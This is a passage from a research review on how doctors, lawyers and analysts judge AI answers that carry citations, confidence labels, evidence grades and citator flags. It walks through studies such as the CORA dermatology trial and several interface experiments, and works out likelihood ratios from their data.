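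Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust was then 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This makes sense, because a hint about accuracy is of little use once someone knows the truth. Doctors and lawyers rarely find out so quickly, and may have acted on the answer by the time they do.

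Trust fell further between the two ratings when people had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than when they had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to be cautious about showing high confidence. Part of the difference may be because people trusted high-confidence answers more to begin with.

The experiment may understate what indicators can do in practice, because people saw a single static image, could not open the sources and had no decision to make.

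### Which findings may not apply to professionals

The small effect of links on trust may be even smaller for professionals. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. But people with degrees trusted AI answers more to begin with, so the smaller effect does not mean they were more sceptical overall.

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer. A cardiologist who asks about a common drug, however, may recognise a wrong dose without opening the source. The cardiologist's knowledge could also make them less likely to check, just as some of Łajewska and Balog's participants ignored the notes when they felt sure of the subject.

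Professionals also have more reason to check, because a mistake can harm a patient or lead to court sanctions. But checking is harder for them. A participant could answer the question about Brazil by comparing two population figures, whereas a lawyer may have to read a long opinion and then look up whether later courts have followed it. The low click rates among the public therefore do not predict how often lawyers or doctors will check.

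Confidence labels could work better in professions that already agree on what the labels mean, as doctors do with GRADE ratings and lawyers do with a citator's flags. Professionals have no such agreement about a new percentage from an AI tool, so they may find it as ambiguous as Warren and colleagues' interviewees did.

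## Experiments with doctors and law students

Doctors can check a citation against years of training, unlike most participants in the experiments on lay trust. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use that advantage. They built a RAG tool for dermatology called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) and recorded each doctor's answer before and after seeing its advice to calculate RAIR and RSR.

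### How the CORA study worked

The participants were 46 doctors from 21 countries whose work includes skin conditions. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question had three steps:

1. The doctor chose an answer alone.
2. The doctor saw CORA's answer and up to five cited passages from European guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
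3. The doctor kept the first answer or changed it.

The rating question was close to the definition of support: "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" The researchers told the doctors to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right, and repeated the instruction above every rating. A language model had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question or to any of the options, without being given CORA's choice.

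These conditions made checking easier than in ordinary work. The doctors had to rate every passage before continuing, whereas most members of the public never open a source. The questions also suited the tool, because the researchers drew them from the 45.5% of a larger set for which CORA rated the evidence its search had found as sufficient. A doctor with an unusual question would often get weaker passages.

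### More right answers, but some new mistakes

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's advice to 82.6% afterwards. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 17 of those 23 cases, CORA had given a wrong answer. In the other six, CORA had also given the right answer, and the paper does not explain why the doctors changed theirs.

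The doctors still did worse with CORA than CORA did alone. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the doctors had accepted all of CORA's right answers and kept all of their own right answers, they would have been right in 94% of the decisions.

RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the doctors were not simply deferring to the tool. Both scores, however, depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

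| | Doctor found a supporting passage | Doctor found none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the support a doctor sees does not reliably indicate whether the answer is right. They emphasise the lower left cell, where doctors gave up 15 of 23 right answers after finding support for a wrong one. They argue that a citation on the right subject that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

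The upper row is just as important. The doctors failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA, 28 of them despite finding support and 33 when they found none. That is more than three times the 17 right answers they gave up after wrong advice. A patient is no better off when a doctor ends up wrong by rejecting the tool's right answer than by accepting its wrong one. A signal that only made doctors more cautious could therefore have lowered their accuracy in this study.

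### How informative is "supported"?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change someone's belief. Doctors use it for diagnostic tests, where it compares how often a positive result occurs in people with a disease and in people without it. Here, it compares how often doctors judge that a passage supports a right answer with how often they judge that one supports a wrong answer. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is worthless, because it occurs equally often for right and wrong answers.

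Chanda and colleagues do not report likelihood ratios, but their percentages are enough to calculate them. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three found a supporting passage. The implied counts are:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 143 | 11 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 168 | 24 |

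The two ratios are then:

ratio for "supported" = (143 ÷ 168) ÷ (11 ÷ 24) = 0.851 ÷ 0.458 ≈ 1.9

ratio for "not supported" = (25 ÷ 168) ÷ (13 ÷ 24) = 0.149 ÷ 0.542 ≈ 0.27

To use a ratio, one multiplies it by the odds that the answer was right before anyone looked at the passages:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

CORA gave 168 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the starting odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. A verdict of "supported" raises those odds to 13 to 1, or a 93% chance. "Not supported" lowers them to about 1.9 to 1, or 66%. This second verdict is more informative, but neither comes close to establishing whether an answer is right. A common rule of thumb in diagnostic testing is that strong evidence multiplies the odds by more than 10 or by less than 0.1.

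The same ratios have different consequences for better and worse tools:

| Share of the tool's answers that are right | Chance of being right if "supported" | Chance of being right if "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 22% |
| 80% | 88% | 52% |
| 87.5% (CORA) | 93% | 66% |
| 95% | 97% | 84% |

A doctor should usually reject an unsupported answer from a poor tool. If the tool is very good, the answer is still probably right, and the missing support is a reason to look for a better source. The table assumes that the ratios stay the same from tool to tool, which may not be true, because a better tool's remaining errors could be the hardest to spot.

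The ratios are also imprecise because there were only 24 wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 2.9 for "supported" and 0.16 to 0.46 for "not supported".

A doctor at work rarely has two colleagues to vote with. The paper's other percentages imply that when individual doctors looked for support in the highlighted passages, they found it for 522 of the 644 right answers they saw and for half of the wrong ones (46 of 92). This gives weaker ratios of 1.6 and 0.38.

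This helps to explain the 33 right answers that doctors rejected for lack of support. Of the 75 cases where the doctor found no support and only one of the doctor and CORA was right, CORA was right in 50. The doctors treated missing support as stronger evidence against CORA than it was. They had little chance to learn otherwise, because the researchers never told them which recommendations were correct.

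### Why the doctors changed their minds

The table of RAIR and RSR does not prove that seeing support made the doctors switch. The doctors rated the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and immediately before deciding whether to change their own. Unsure doctors may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch, while confident doctors may have dismissed the same passage. This would produce the same pattern even if the passages had no effect.

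Only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, because CORA was usually right. The 95% range for RSR runs from 17% to 53% when doctors found support and from 79% to 100% when they did not. These ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The study also cannot show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations. No group saw CORA's answer without the passages, read the passages without CORA's answer, or tried the question again with neither. Some doctors might have corrected themselves by thinking again.

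The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that doctors would judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation. This was sensible for measuring support, but it meant the study did not test source quality. In practice, a doctor would see whether a passage came from a current guideline or an old textbook, and might give the textbook less weight.

A passage can fully support a wrong statement if the source is itself wrong or out of date, as the *Reynolds* opinion did for the overruled abortion standard. An exam question can also have an outdated answer key. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. Some of the 46 verdicts that a source supported a wrong answer may have been accurate readings of the text. To avoid those verdicts, the doctors would have needed information about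 the source, since more careful reading would not have helped.

### The experiment that is still missing

To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation independently. Doctors would see right and wrong recommendations, each with one of four kinds of evidence:

- a passage that supports the recommendation
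- a passage that only matches its subject
- a passage that contradicts it
- no citation

Because the researchers would assign the evidence at random, a doctor's uncertainty could no longer explain both the rating and the switch. Comparison with the group without citations would show what the passages add. If half the recommendations in 736 decisions were wrong and doctors' first answers were right about 71% of the time, about 260 decisions would test resistance to wrong recommendations, instead of 48. However, doctors who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

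As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment with professionals. The nearest match is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, which compared citations, program code and no explanation, for both correct and incorrect claims. Its participants were crowd workers judging claims about data, so we can learn little from it about doctors reading guidelines. Showing doctors each source's name and date would also test whether they give less weight to a weak or outdated source, which neither study did.

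### Wrong advice without citations

Other experiments have given doctors wrong advice without displaying sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Chanda and colleagues report that these doctors were less accurate despite their training. Advice without citations can therefore mislead doctors, and some of the switching in the CORA study may also have been a response to the advice itself.

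Experience seems to protect doctors from being misled by a persuasive AI explanation, at least when they form their own view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. For the public, explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

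But doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it noticeably more. Every doctor in the CORA study answered before seeing the AI's advice, so professionals who consult a tool before forming a view may resist wrong advice less often than those doctors did.

The format of the advice can also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in a radiology experiment. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, doctors followed it 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a standard answer and about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a list of possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. A reliability signal that works well with a single answer may therefore need to be tested separately with a list.

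### Law students with two AI tools

The best-known trial in law compared AI tools, not ways of signalling reliability. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested Vincent AI, a legal RAG product from the publisher vLex, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason before it answers. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The researchers assigned the tools at random. The tasks, developed with working lawyers, included writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

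Both tools improved the students' work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports substantially higher quality in four of the six tasks. Productivity rose significantly in five. In the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The published version gives a range of 50% to 130% for the two tools together.

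Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work also contained some hallucinations, such as made-up cases or facts. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertises that Vincent hallucinated less than the students did, but in their summary the researchers describe the two as roughly the same, which is the safer reading.

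This is good evidence that a RAG tool can speed up legal work without adding invented material, but it does not show that citations or links were the reason. Vincent and o1-preview differed in their models, interfaces and access to legal sources, and no group used Vincent with its links removed. Vincent's output may have contained less invented material to begin with, or its links may have helped students catch it. A law firm deciding whether to pay for a better database or a better display of sources needs to know which explanation is right.

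A count of hallucinations may also miss real cases that a tool misapplied, like those in Magesh and colleagues' audit. A student using Vincent could cite only real cases and still rely on one that had been overruled.

In a later trial at Minnesota, about 100 second- and third-year law students synthesised legal materials, applied the rules and revised their analysis. Midwest Frontier AI attributes the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, to Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz and dates it to April 2026. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* reports that students who used AI early also did better after the researchers took it away.

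Schwarcz attributes the improvement to a stronger understanding of the legal framework and authorities. If that is right, using AI early could help a lawyer notice a wrong citation later. But the trial measured the quality of the students' reasoning, so any effect on noticing wrong citations is a guess.

### Trials with doctors and financial analysts

A trial with specialists had the same difficulty as the first law-student trial. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 urologists to assess ten cancer cases with answers from ChatGPT and from UroBot, a RAG tool that shows references in the text and previews of the source. The urologists rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for ease of verifying sources (84% against 35%). They also trusted it more, but this may be because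 its answers were better. The trial did not measure whether the previews helped them reject UroBot's wrong recommendations.

In a larger trial, the main problem was good advice that doctors did not use. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 generalist doctors in the United States six cases each, based on questions that real doctors had sent to specialists. The doctors could use no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. They wrote better management plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored lower than leading models alone.

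The transcripts showed that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out of their plans. Adding all its suggestions to the doctors' plans would have raised their scores above the model's. The automatic grader was strict about steps that a doctor implied but did not write down, so part of the gap may be due to brevity. Even so, the result resembles the 61 right answers from CORA that doctors did not adopt. The researchers did not evaluate citations, so it is unknown whether a supporting source beside each suggestion would have persuaded more doctors to include it.

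The same paper tested four clinical RAG tools without doctors, and these tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors of all the systems. Across the systems, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. A doctor will not discover these omissions by checking every citation in the answer.

A trial comparing a clinical RAG tool with a general model when used by doctors has finished, but no results appear to be public. Tundra Space's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 41 participants and a completion date of December 2025.

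In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) ran a small test at the US Federal Reserve. Three analysts answered questions about the public reports of nine large European banks, and the researchers compared these answers with those of an earlier team that had thoroughly checked its work.

| How the analysts worked | Answers that agreed with the earlier team | Average time per question |
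|---|---|---|
| Searched the PDFs without AI | 52.9% | 4.0 minutes |
| Had to accept the tool's first answer | 58.9% | 0.3 minutes |
| Could ask the tool again or open the PDFs | 65.9% | 1.2 minutes |

The freedom to check seems to have justified the extra minute, but the analysts may also have benefited from practice, because they worked in the last condition at least two weeks after the others, on questions they had already answered with the tool. Opening the documents did not significantly predict a right answer. The researchers think this is because the analysts opened them more often for harder questions (38% to 39% of cases) than for easy ones (24%).

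The three people also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The analyst who knew most about AI tools improved from 33% without AI to 75% when free to check its answers. The one who knew most about banking did best without the tool, scoring 73%, compared with 60% when forced to accept its answers and 67% when free to check them. With three participants, these differences could be chance, but they are a reason for a firm to test a tool on its own experts before assuming they will catch its mistakes.

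## User tests of interface designs

Developers can't change how much experience a doctor or analyst has, but they can change what a tool shows beside its answers. The main designs answer different questions:

| Design | What the reader sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered link | A number that opens the source | Which document does this come from? |
| Highlighted passage | The relevant words marked in the source | Does the document support the statement? |
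| Claim-by-claim evidence | Each claim in the answer matched to a claim in a source | Which parts have support, and what did the answer leave out? |
| Separate answers per source | One answer for each document | Do the sources agree? |
| Confidence label | "High" or "85%" | How likely is the answer to be right? |
| Evidence grade | "Moderate certainty" | How strong is the research? |
| Citator flag | A red or yellow symbol | Is this case still good law? |
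| Warning of weak retrieval | A note that the search found little | Did the tool have enough to answer from? |

None of these designs, not even a highlighted passage, shows that a citation is faithful.

### Three tests with professionals

Three studies tested some of these designs on professionals in their own fields. In *Exploring Trust & Transparency in AI*, Ravi and Sindhgatta (2025) showed 50 financial professionals a RAG tool with confidence labels and highlighted sources. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested claim-by-claim evidence on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals coloured underlines showing a rating for each quotation.

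| Study | Trust | Understanding | Behaviour | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi and Sindhgatta | Rose with labels and highlighting together | Improved with highlighting | Not measured | Not measured |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Fell | Not measured | No significant change in editing | Not measured |
| Xu and colleagues | Rose | Not measured | More hovering over citations | Not measured |

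A hospital or law firm would most want to know about appropriate reliance, which none of the three studies measured.

### Highlighting and confidence labels

A tool for financial professionals marked each response as low, medium or high confidence and highlighted sections of the source PDFs. Confidence labels alone did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.080), but labels with highlighting did (p = 0.0036). Highlighting also significantly improved understanding (p = 0.0021).

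Ravi and Sindhgatta conclude that highlighting does more than confidence labels. This is plausible, but the two p-values for trust do not establish it, because fairly similar increases in trust can have p-values on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. A direct comparison of the designs would be better evidence.

The tool highlighted sections that were semantically similar to the answer. These sections may not have influenced the answer, although the study's summary describes them as the ones the AI actually used. An analyst can use a highlight to check whether the section supports the answer, but not to learn where the answer came from.

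The same tool gave a separate answer for each report, plus a summary of where the reports agreed and differed. This suits financial research, where two brokers can disagree about a company's prospects without either getting a fact wrong, and a single blended answer could hide the disagreement. The study did not test this feature separately, but 27 of the 50 participants valued the ability to branch off and question one report in depth. Fifteen wanted more control over the sources, such as a shortlist of reports they trusted. These are preferences, and in Warren and colleagues' experiment on confidence labels, users' preferences were a poor guide to what affected their trust.

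### Claim-by-claim evidence

PaperTrail splits the answer and the source papers into claims and matches the two sets. A reader who clicks on a claim in the answer sees the matching source claim and its evidence. Teal cards show the source claims that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant ones that it leaves out. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer covers.

The red cards make PaperTrail unusual, because most designs don't show omissions. The cards can only reveal omissions from papers the tool already has, so a lawyer using a similar design would not learn of a decision the search had missed. The cards also depend on a language model to extract the claims. In a separate check on biomedical abstracts, the model recovered 88% of the claims human annotators had marked.

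Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one in PaperTrail and the other in a simpler interface that showed the source text behind a highlighted sentence. The researchers randomised which interface came first.

Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface, a significant difference. But participants changed the drafts by about the same amount. The researchers measured this with the formula:

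reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

Common words such as "the" did not count. A score of 1 means the person left the draft unchanged. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This formula treats all edits alike. Suppose a draft has 150 countable words, including one false number. A researcher who corrects only that number scores 0.99. Another who leaves it in but rewords 40 other words scores 0.73, and so appears to rely less on the tool. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people make better edits without affecting the score, or made no difference.

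The test conditions also discouraged checking. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question. Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one said this made them rely more on the AI. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 versus 5.05 out of 7), and one found it cluttered on a laptop screen. A professional with a deadline may face similar pressures, so a detailed display has to be fast and easy to scan.

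### Coloured underlines

Xu and colleagues tested a lighter design with screenwriters, journalists, documentary makers and others, who developed climate stories using a tool that searched 162 research documents. Both versions of the tool gave quotations with numbered links. One also underlined each quotation to show how closely it matched the source, with green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking on the quotation opened the source at that passage.

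Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines. The average number of hovers over citations per participant rose from 3.5 to 21.4, which the researchers interpret as more checking. But 525 of the 555 total hovers were on the underlines, which the other version did not have, and some of these may have happened as people moved the mouse across the text. Total hovers on the numbered links fell from about 90 to 30.

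Opening a source is a better sign of checking. Participants opened sources 2.6 times on average with the underlines and 1.8 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds with the underlines, perhaps because the link took them straight to the quotation.

Among people who used both the underlines and the numbered links, each low-confidence underline received 3.2 hovers on average, compared with 0.9 for each high-confidence one. The researchers checked all 84 quotations that had scored as partial or weak matches and confirmed that 79 were faulty, including 37 that were fabricated and 36 that were misattributed. They did not check the other 1,256 quotations in the same way or record whether participants noticed faulty quotations.

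A green underline means only that the quoted words are in the document. One participant found answers about hydrogen misleading, and another noticed outdated sources. An exact quotation from an outdated source would still be underlined in green. Another participant reported trusting the tool more after seeing a score of 100%, which is a good reason to trust the wording of a quotation but not its truth.

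PaperTrail lowered users' trust and the underlines raised it, although both studies used the same trust questionnaire. This may be because the underlines were mostly reassuring, with about 94% of quotations scoring as strong matches, while PaperTrail drew attention to what each answer had left out. Neither change was necessarily an improvement, because the right level of trust depends on how accurate the answers were.

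Neither study followed people beyond a short trial, and habits may change with use. Sobha (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*, had policy experts at the Dutch finance ministry use a basic RAG tool in two sessions four weeks apart. Their reliance on it increased, even though experts produced better work without it. A signal that prompts checking on the first day should therefore be retested after a month.

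### Warnings of weak retrieval

The storytelling tool refused to answer when its documents did not contain enough information. One participant called these refusals "hard stops" and would have preferred a partial answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tool either give the part of the answer that its documents support and state what is missing, or propose a better question.

A partial answer that states what is missing would probably suit professionals too. A lawyer could use the statute the tool found and search elsewhere for cases. The wording needs care because the dermatology doctors in the CORA study often rejected correct answers when they saw no support for them. "The search found no guideline on this dose" would be better than "low confidence" because it describes what happened and leaves open whether the answer is correct. Nobody appears to have tested these alternatives on professionals.

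### How citator flags are made

Lawyers had a signal of source quality long before they had AI tools. According to LexisNexis (2025), its citator, Shepard's, has tracked since 1873 whether American cases are still good law. Its attorney-editors assess how later decisions treat a case and describe the treatment with standard phrases. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and analysis phrases* explains that each phrase has a fixed signal, such as green for "Followed by".

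KeyCite, the Thomson Reuters citator, mainly uses two warning flags. A red flag marks a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. A yellow flag, according to Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?*, marks a case that later courts have treated negatively but not reversed or overruled.

A flag describes the whole case, while a lawyer usually relies on one point in it. If a red flag concerns a different point, a lawyer who rejects the case because of it could lose a sound authority. The colour also may not show why the warning is there. In Canada, according to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*, a yellow flag can mean either that a later treatment is negative or that editors have not yet analysed a new treatment.

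### How often citators disagree

In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared three citators: Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) recounts that he began with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984. He then collected 357 instances in which a later decision cited one of them and at least one citator labelled the treatment negative, and read the later opinions himself.

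All three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 instances (15%). Their labels for the kind of negative treatment matched in 40 (11%). Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives Hellyer's overall failure rates, which include missed and wrongly described treatments, as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. BCite's high rate probably explains much of the disagreement.

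Some of the errors were serious. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), every citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had overruled, and one mislabelled three. Some errors also led to others, because a citator that mislabels an overruling may also mislabel later decisions that mention it.

Hellyer counted individual citations, so these rates do not mean that a third of the flags on Westlaw or Lexis are wrong. A case can keep the right red flag even if the citator misses one of several criticisms. Many of the treatments were also mild. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused 239 of Hellyer's instances. In 65% of them, "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable label for how the later court treated the case, a label that often means only that the facts were different. In 13%, the later decision had invalidated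 the case or recognised that another decision had.

The more recent comparisons come from companies that sell citators. Filevine, which launched its own in 2026, looked up negative treatments of one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. These figures would fit 12 shared decisions out of 29, which would mean Westlaw listed 12 of the 13 decisions on Lexis. LexisNexis' *Shepard’s Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* reports 114 cases from 2024 that KeyCite got wrong and Shepard's got right. Because it reports only cases of that kind, it does not give an error rate for either product.

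Language models might eventually do some of the editors' work. Demir and Canbaz gave four models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case and asked them to label how the court treated it. With five broad categories, the best model chose an acceptable label 79.1% of the time, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. The model also missed 9 of the 30 invalidations, the errors most likely to harm a client. With finer labels, the best score was 67.7%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

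### Citator flags in AI answers

LexisNexis now has a warning for the problem that *Reynolds* illustrated, where a sound decision describes law that is no longer in force. Its orange "At Risk" signal marks a case that relied on a second case for a point of law that a third later overruled. The signal appears with a short explanation in the company's AI assistant and search results. If it works as LexisNexis describes, it should flag a decision that relied on *Casey*. The lawyer still has to read the explanation to see whether the problem affects the point in the AI's answer.

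Another LexisNexis feature, Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, performs a simpler check by flagging citations that the company cannot match to its own sources. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) points out that this apparently confirms that a case exists but not that it supports the statement. "Citation found" would be a clearer name than "trust marker", especially since some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a confidence label to mean that the AI had already checked the answer.

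According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, the company's AI research tool, Deep Research, takes KeyCite flags into account as it analyses a question and keeps a log of the sources it consulted. Using the flags during research could keep bad law out of an answer. But a lawyer also needs to see them, because a tool that drops a flagged case without showing the flag may still repeat the case's reasoning. Magesh and colleagues suspected that an earlier Westlaw product did this. The log would help if it listed each rejected case and the reason for rejecting it.

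Filevine's citator checks a passage instead of a whole case. A lawyer highlights a sentence in an opinion, and the software searches for later decisions that undermine it, including ones that never cite the opinion. Language models then rate the severity of each conflict and explain it. This approach better suits AI answers, which usually rely on one proposition. But a lawyer who checks one passage may not learn that a court reversed the decision on another issue. Filevine acknowledged this problem to Legal Tech Monitor and had not tested whether highlighting the full opinion would solve it.

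The company did test a related tool, which checks the citations in a legal brief, on 68 briefs from cases in which a judge had identified possible AI errors. The tool found the defects that the courts had flagged, but it marked 38.2% of the 2,073 citations for review, or about 12 per brief. It rated 8.4% as severe. A lawyer who receives 12 warnings may check only the severe ones. Every brief came from a case with known problems, so the test does not show how often the tool would raise false alarms about a sound brief.

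No published experiment appears to compare lawyers' decisions with and without a citator flag beside an AI answer. The argument for flags rests on lawyers' long use of them and on audits in which overruled cases caused errors. A tool should therefore link each flag to the decision that caused it, so lawyers can check the citator editor's judgement.

### Evidence grades in clinical tools

A clinical tool could display an evidence grade in the same way. Because a grade applies to one outcome, the tool should name that outcome, as in "moderate certainty that the drug reduces hospital admissions".

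It is safest to copy a grade from the guideline or review that assigned it, together with the outcome and the date. If the source has no grade, the tool should show "not graded". Having a language model assign one is riskier, because models are poor at producing such grades and a doctor might mistake the output for a panel's judgement.

Guidelines that use GRADE also rate each recommendation as strong or weak, separately from the certainty of the evidence. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment despite low certainty, for instance when patients could die without it. A tool that merges the two ratings into one coloured badge would lose this distinction. As with citator flags, no experiment appears to have tested whether grades in a RAG tool help doctors reject its wrong answers.

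### What a citation could show

The table below applies these findings to three statements: the claim about car searches that Lexis+ AI attributed to *Arturo D.*, an invented hospital guideline, and the Point72 holding from the NumTrace test.

| Field | Case | Clinical guideline | Shareholding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Police may search a car for the driver's identification | Start adults on 5 mg | The group held 2,854,645 Take-Two shares | – |
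| Source and version | *In re Arturo D.*, California Supreme Court, 2002 | Hospital guideline, 2026 edition | Form 13F reports for the end of 2022 | Links tested on the public; version by reasoning |
| Exact passage | The paragraph that allows the search | The sentence giving the dose | The rows that add up to the total | Tested for trust and understanding, not for decisions |
| What it applies to | Searches under California law | Adults with normal kidney function | Point72 and its affiliates together; number of shares | Reasoning from audits |
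| Status | Overruled on this point by *People v. Lopez*, 2019 | Current; replaces the 2021 edition | Latest version of each report | Reasoning and legal practice |
| Strength | None on this point; binding in California before *Lopez* | Moderate certainty for fewer hospital admissions | Primary filings | Reasoning |
| Last checked | Date of the citator check | Date of the search for newer editions | Date of the search for amendments | Reasoning |

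The best evidence is for clickable links to sources, which helped members of the public tell right answers from wrong ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The evidence for pointing readers to the exact passage comes from ratings in Ravi and Sindhgatta's study and from analysts in the FinGround trial who preferred citations that identified a table cell. Neither study showed that pointing to the passage led to better decisions.

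The other fields are worth showing because audits found errors they could reveal. The entry "Point72 and its affiliates together" lets an analyst see whether the shareholding figure covers the whole group. The status field matters most for the legal claim, because without it the passage in *Arturo D.* would appear to settle the question. A tool can display these fields correctly only if it has looked them up, and a wrong entry could be more persuasive than a missing one.

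The date a source was last checked matters because its status can change after a lawyer saves an answer. LexisNexis explains that a Shepard's report shows the signal as it stood when the user requested it. The same would apply to an AI answer pasted into a memo.

An empty field can also mislead. On Westlaw, a case without a flag is generally valid, so a lawyer may take a missing flag in an AI tool as a sign that the case is valid, even if the tool never checked a citator. When no citator has been checked, the field should show "not checked".

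The table leaves out a confidence percentage because people disagree about what it means. It has six fields for each citation, which could produce the clutter that PaperTrail's users disliked. A tool could show the passage and any status warning beside the statement, and the other fields on a click. A warning should also appear beside the statement if the scope does not match the question, as when a figure covers one firm and the analyst asked about a group. This layout is a proposal based on reasoning. A firm could test it by planting known errors in a set of answers and counting how many its staff catch.

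## Court records, surveys and professional rules

Court decisions, surveys and professional rules come from ordinary work, where a missed error can lose a client's case or harm a patient. In experiments, researchers observe people for only an hour or two, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. But the evidence from ordinary work mostly covers the errors somebody caught and the checks people say they make.

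### The AI Hallucination Cases database

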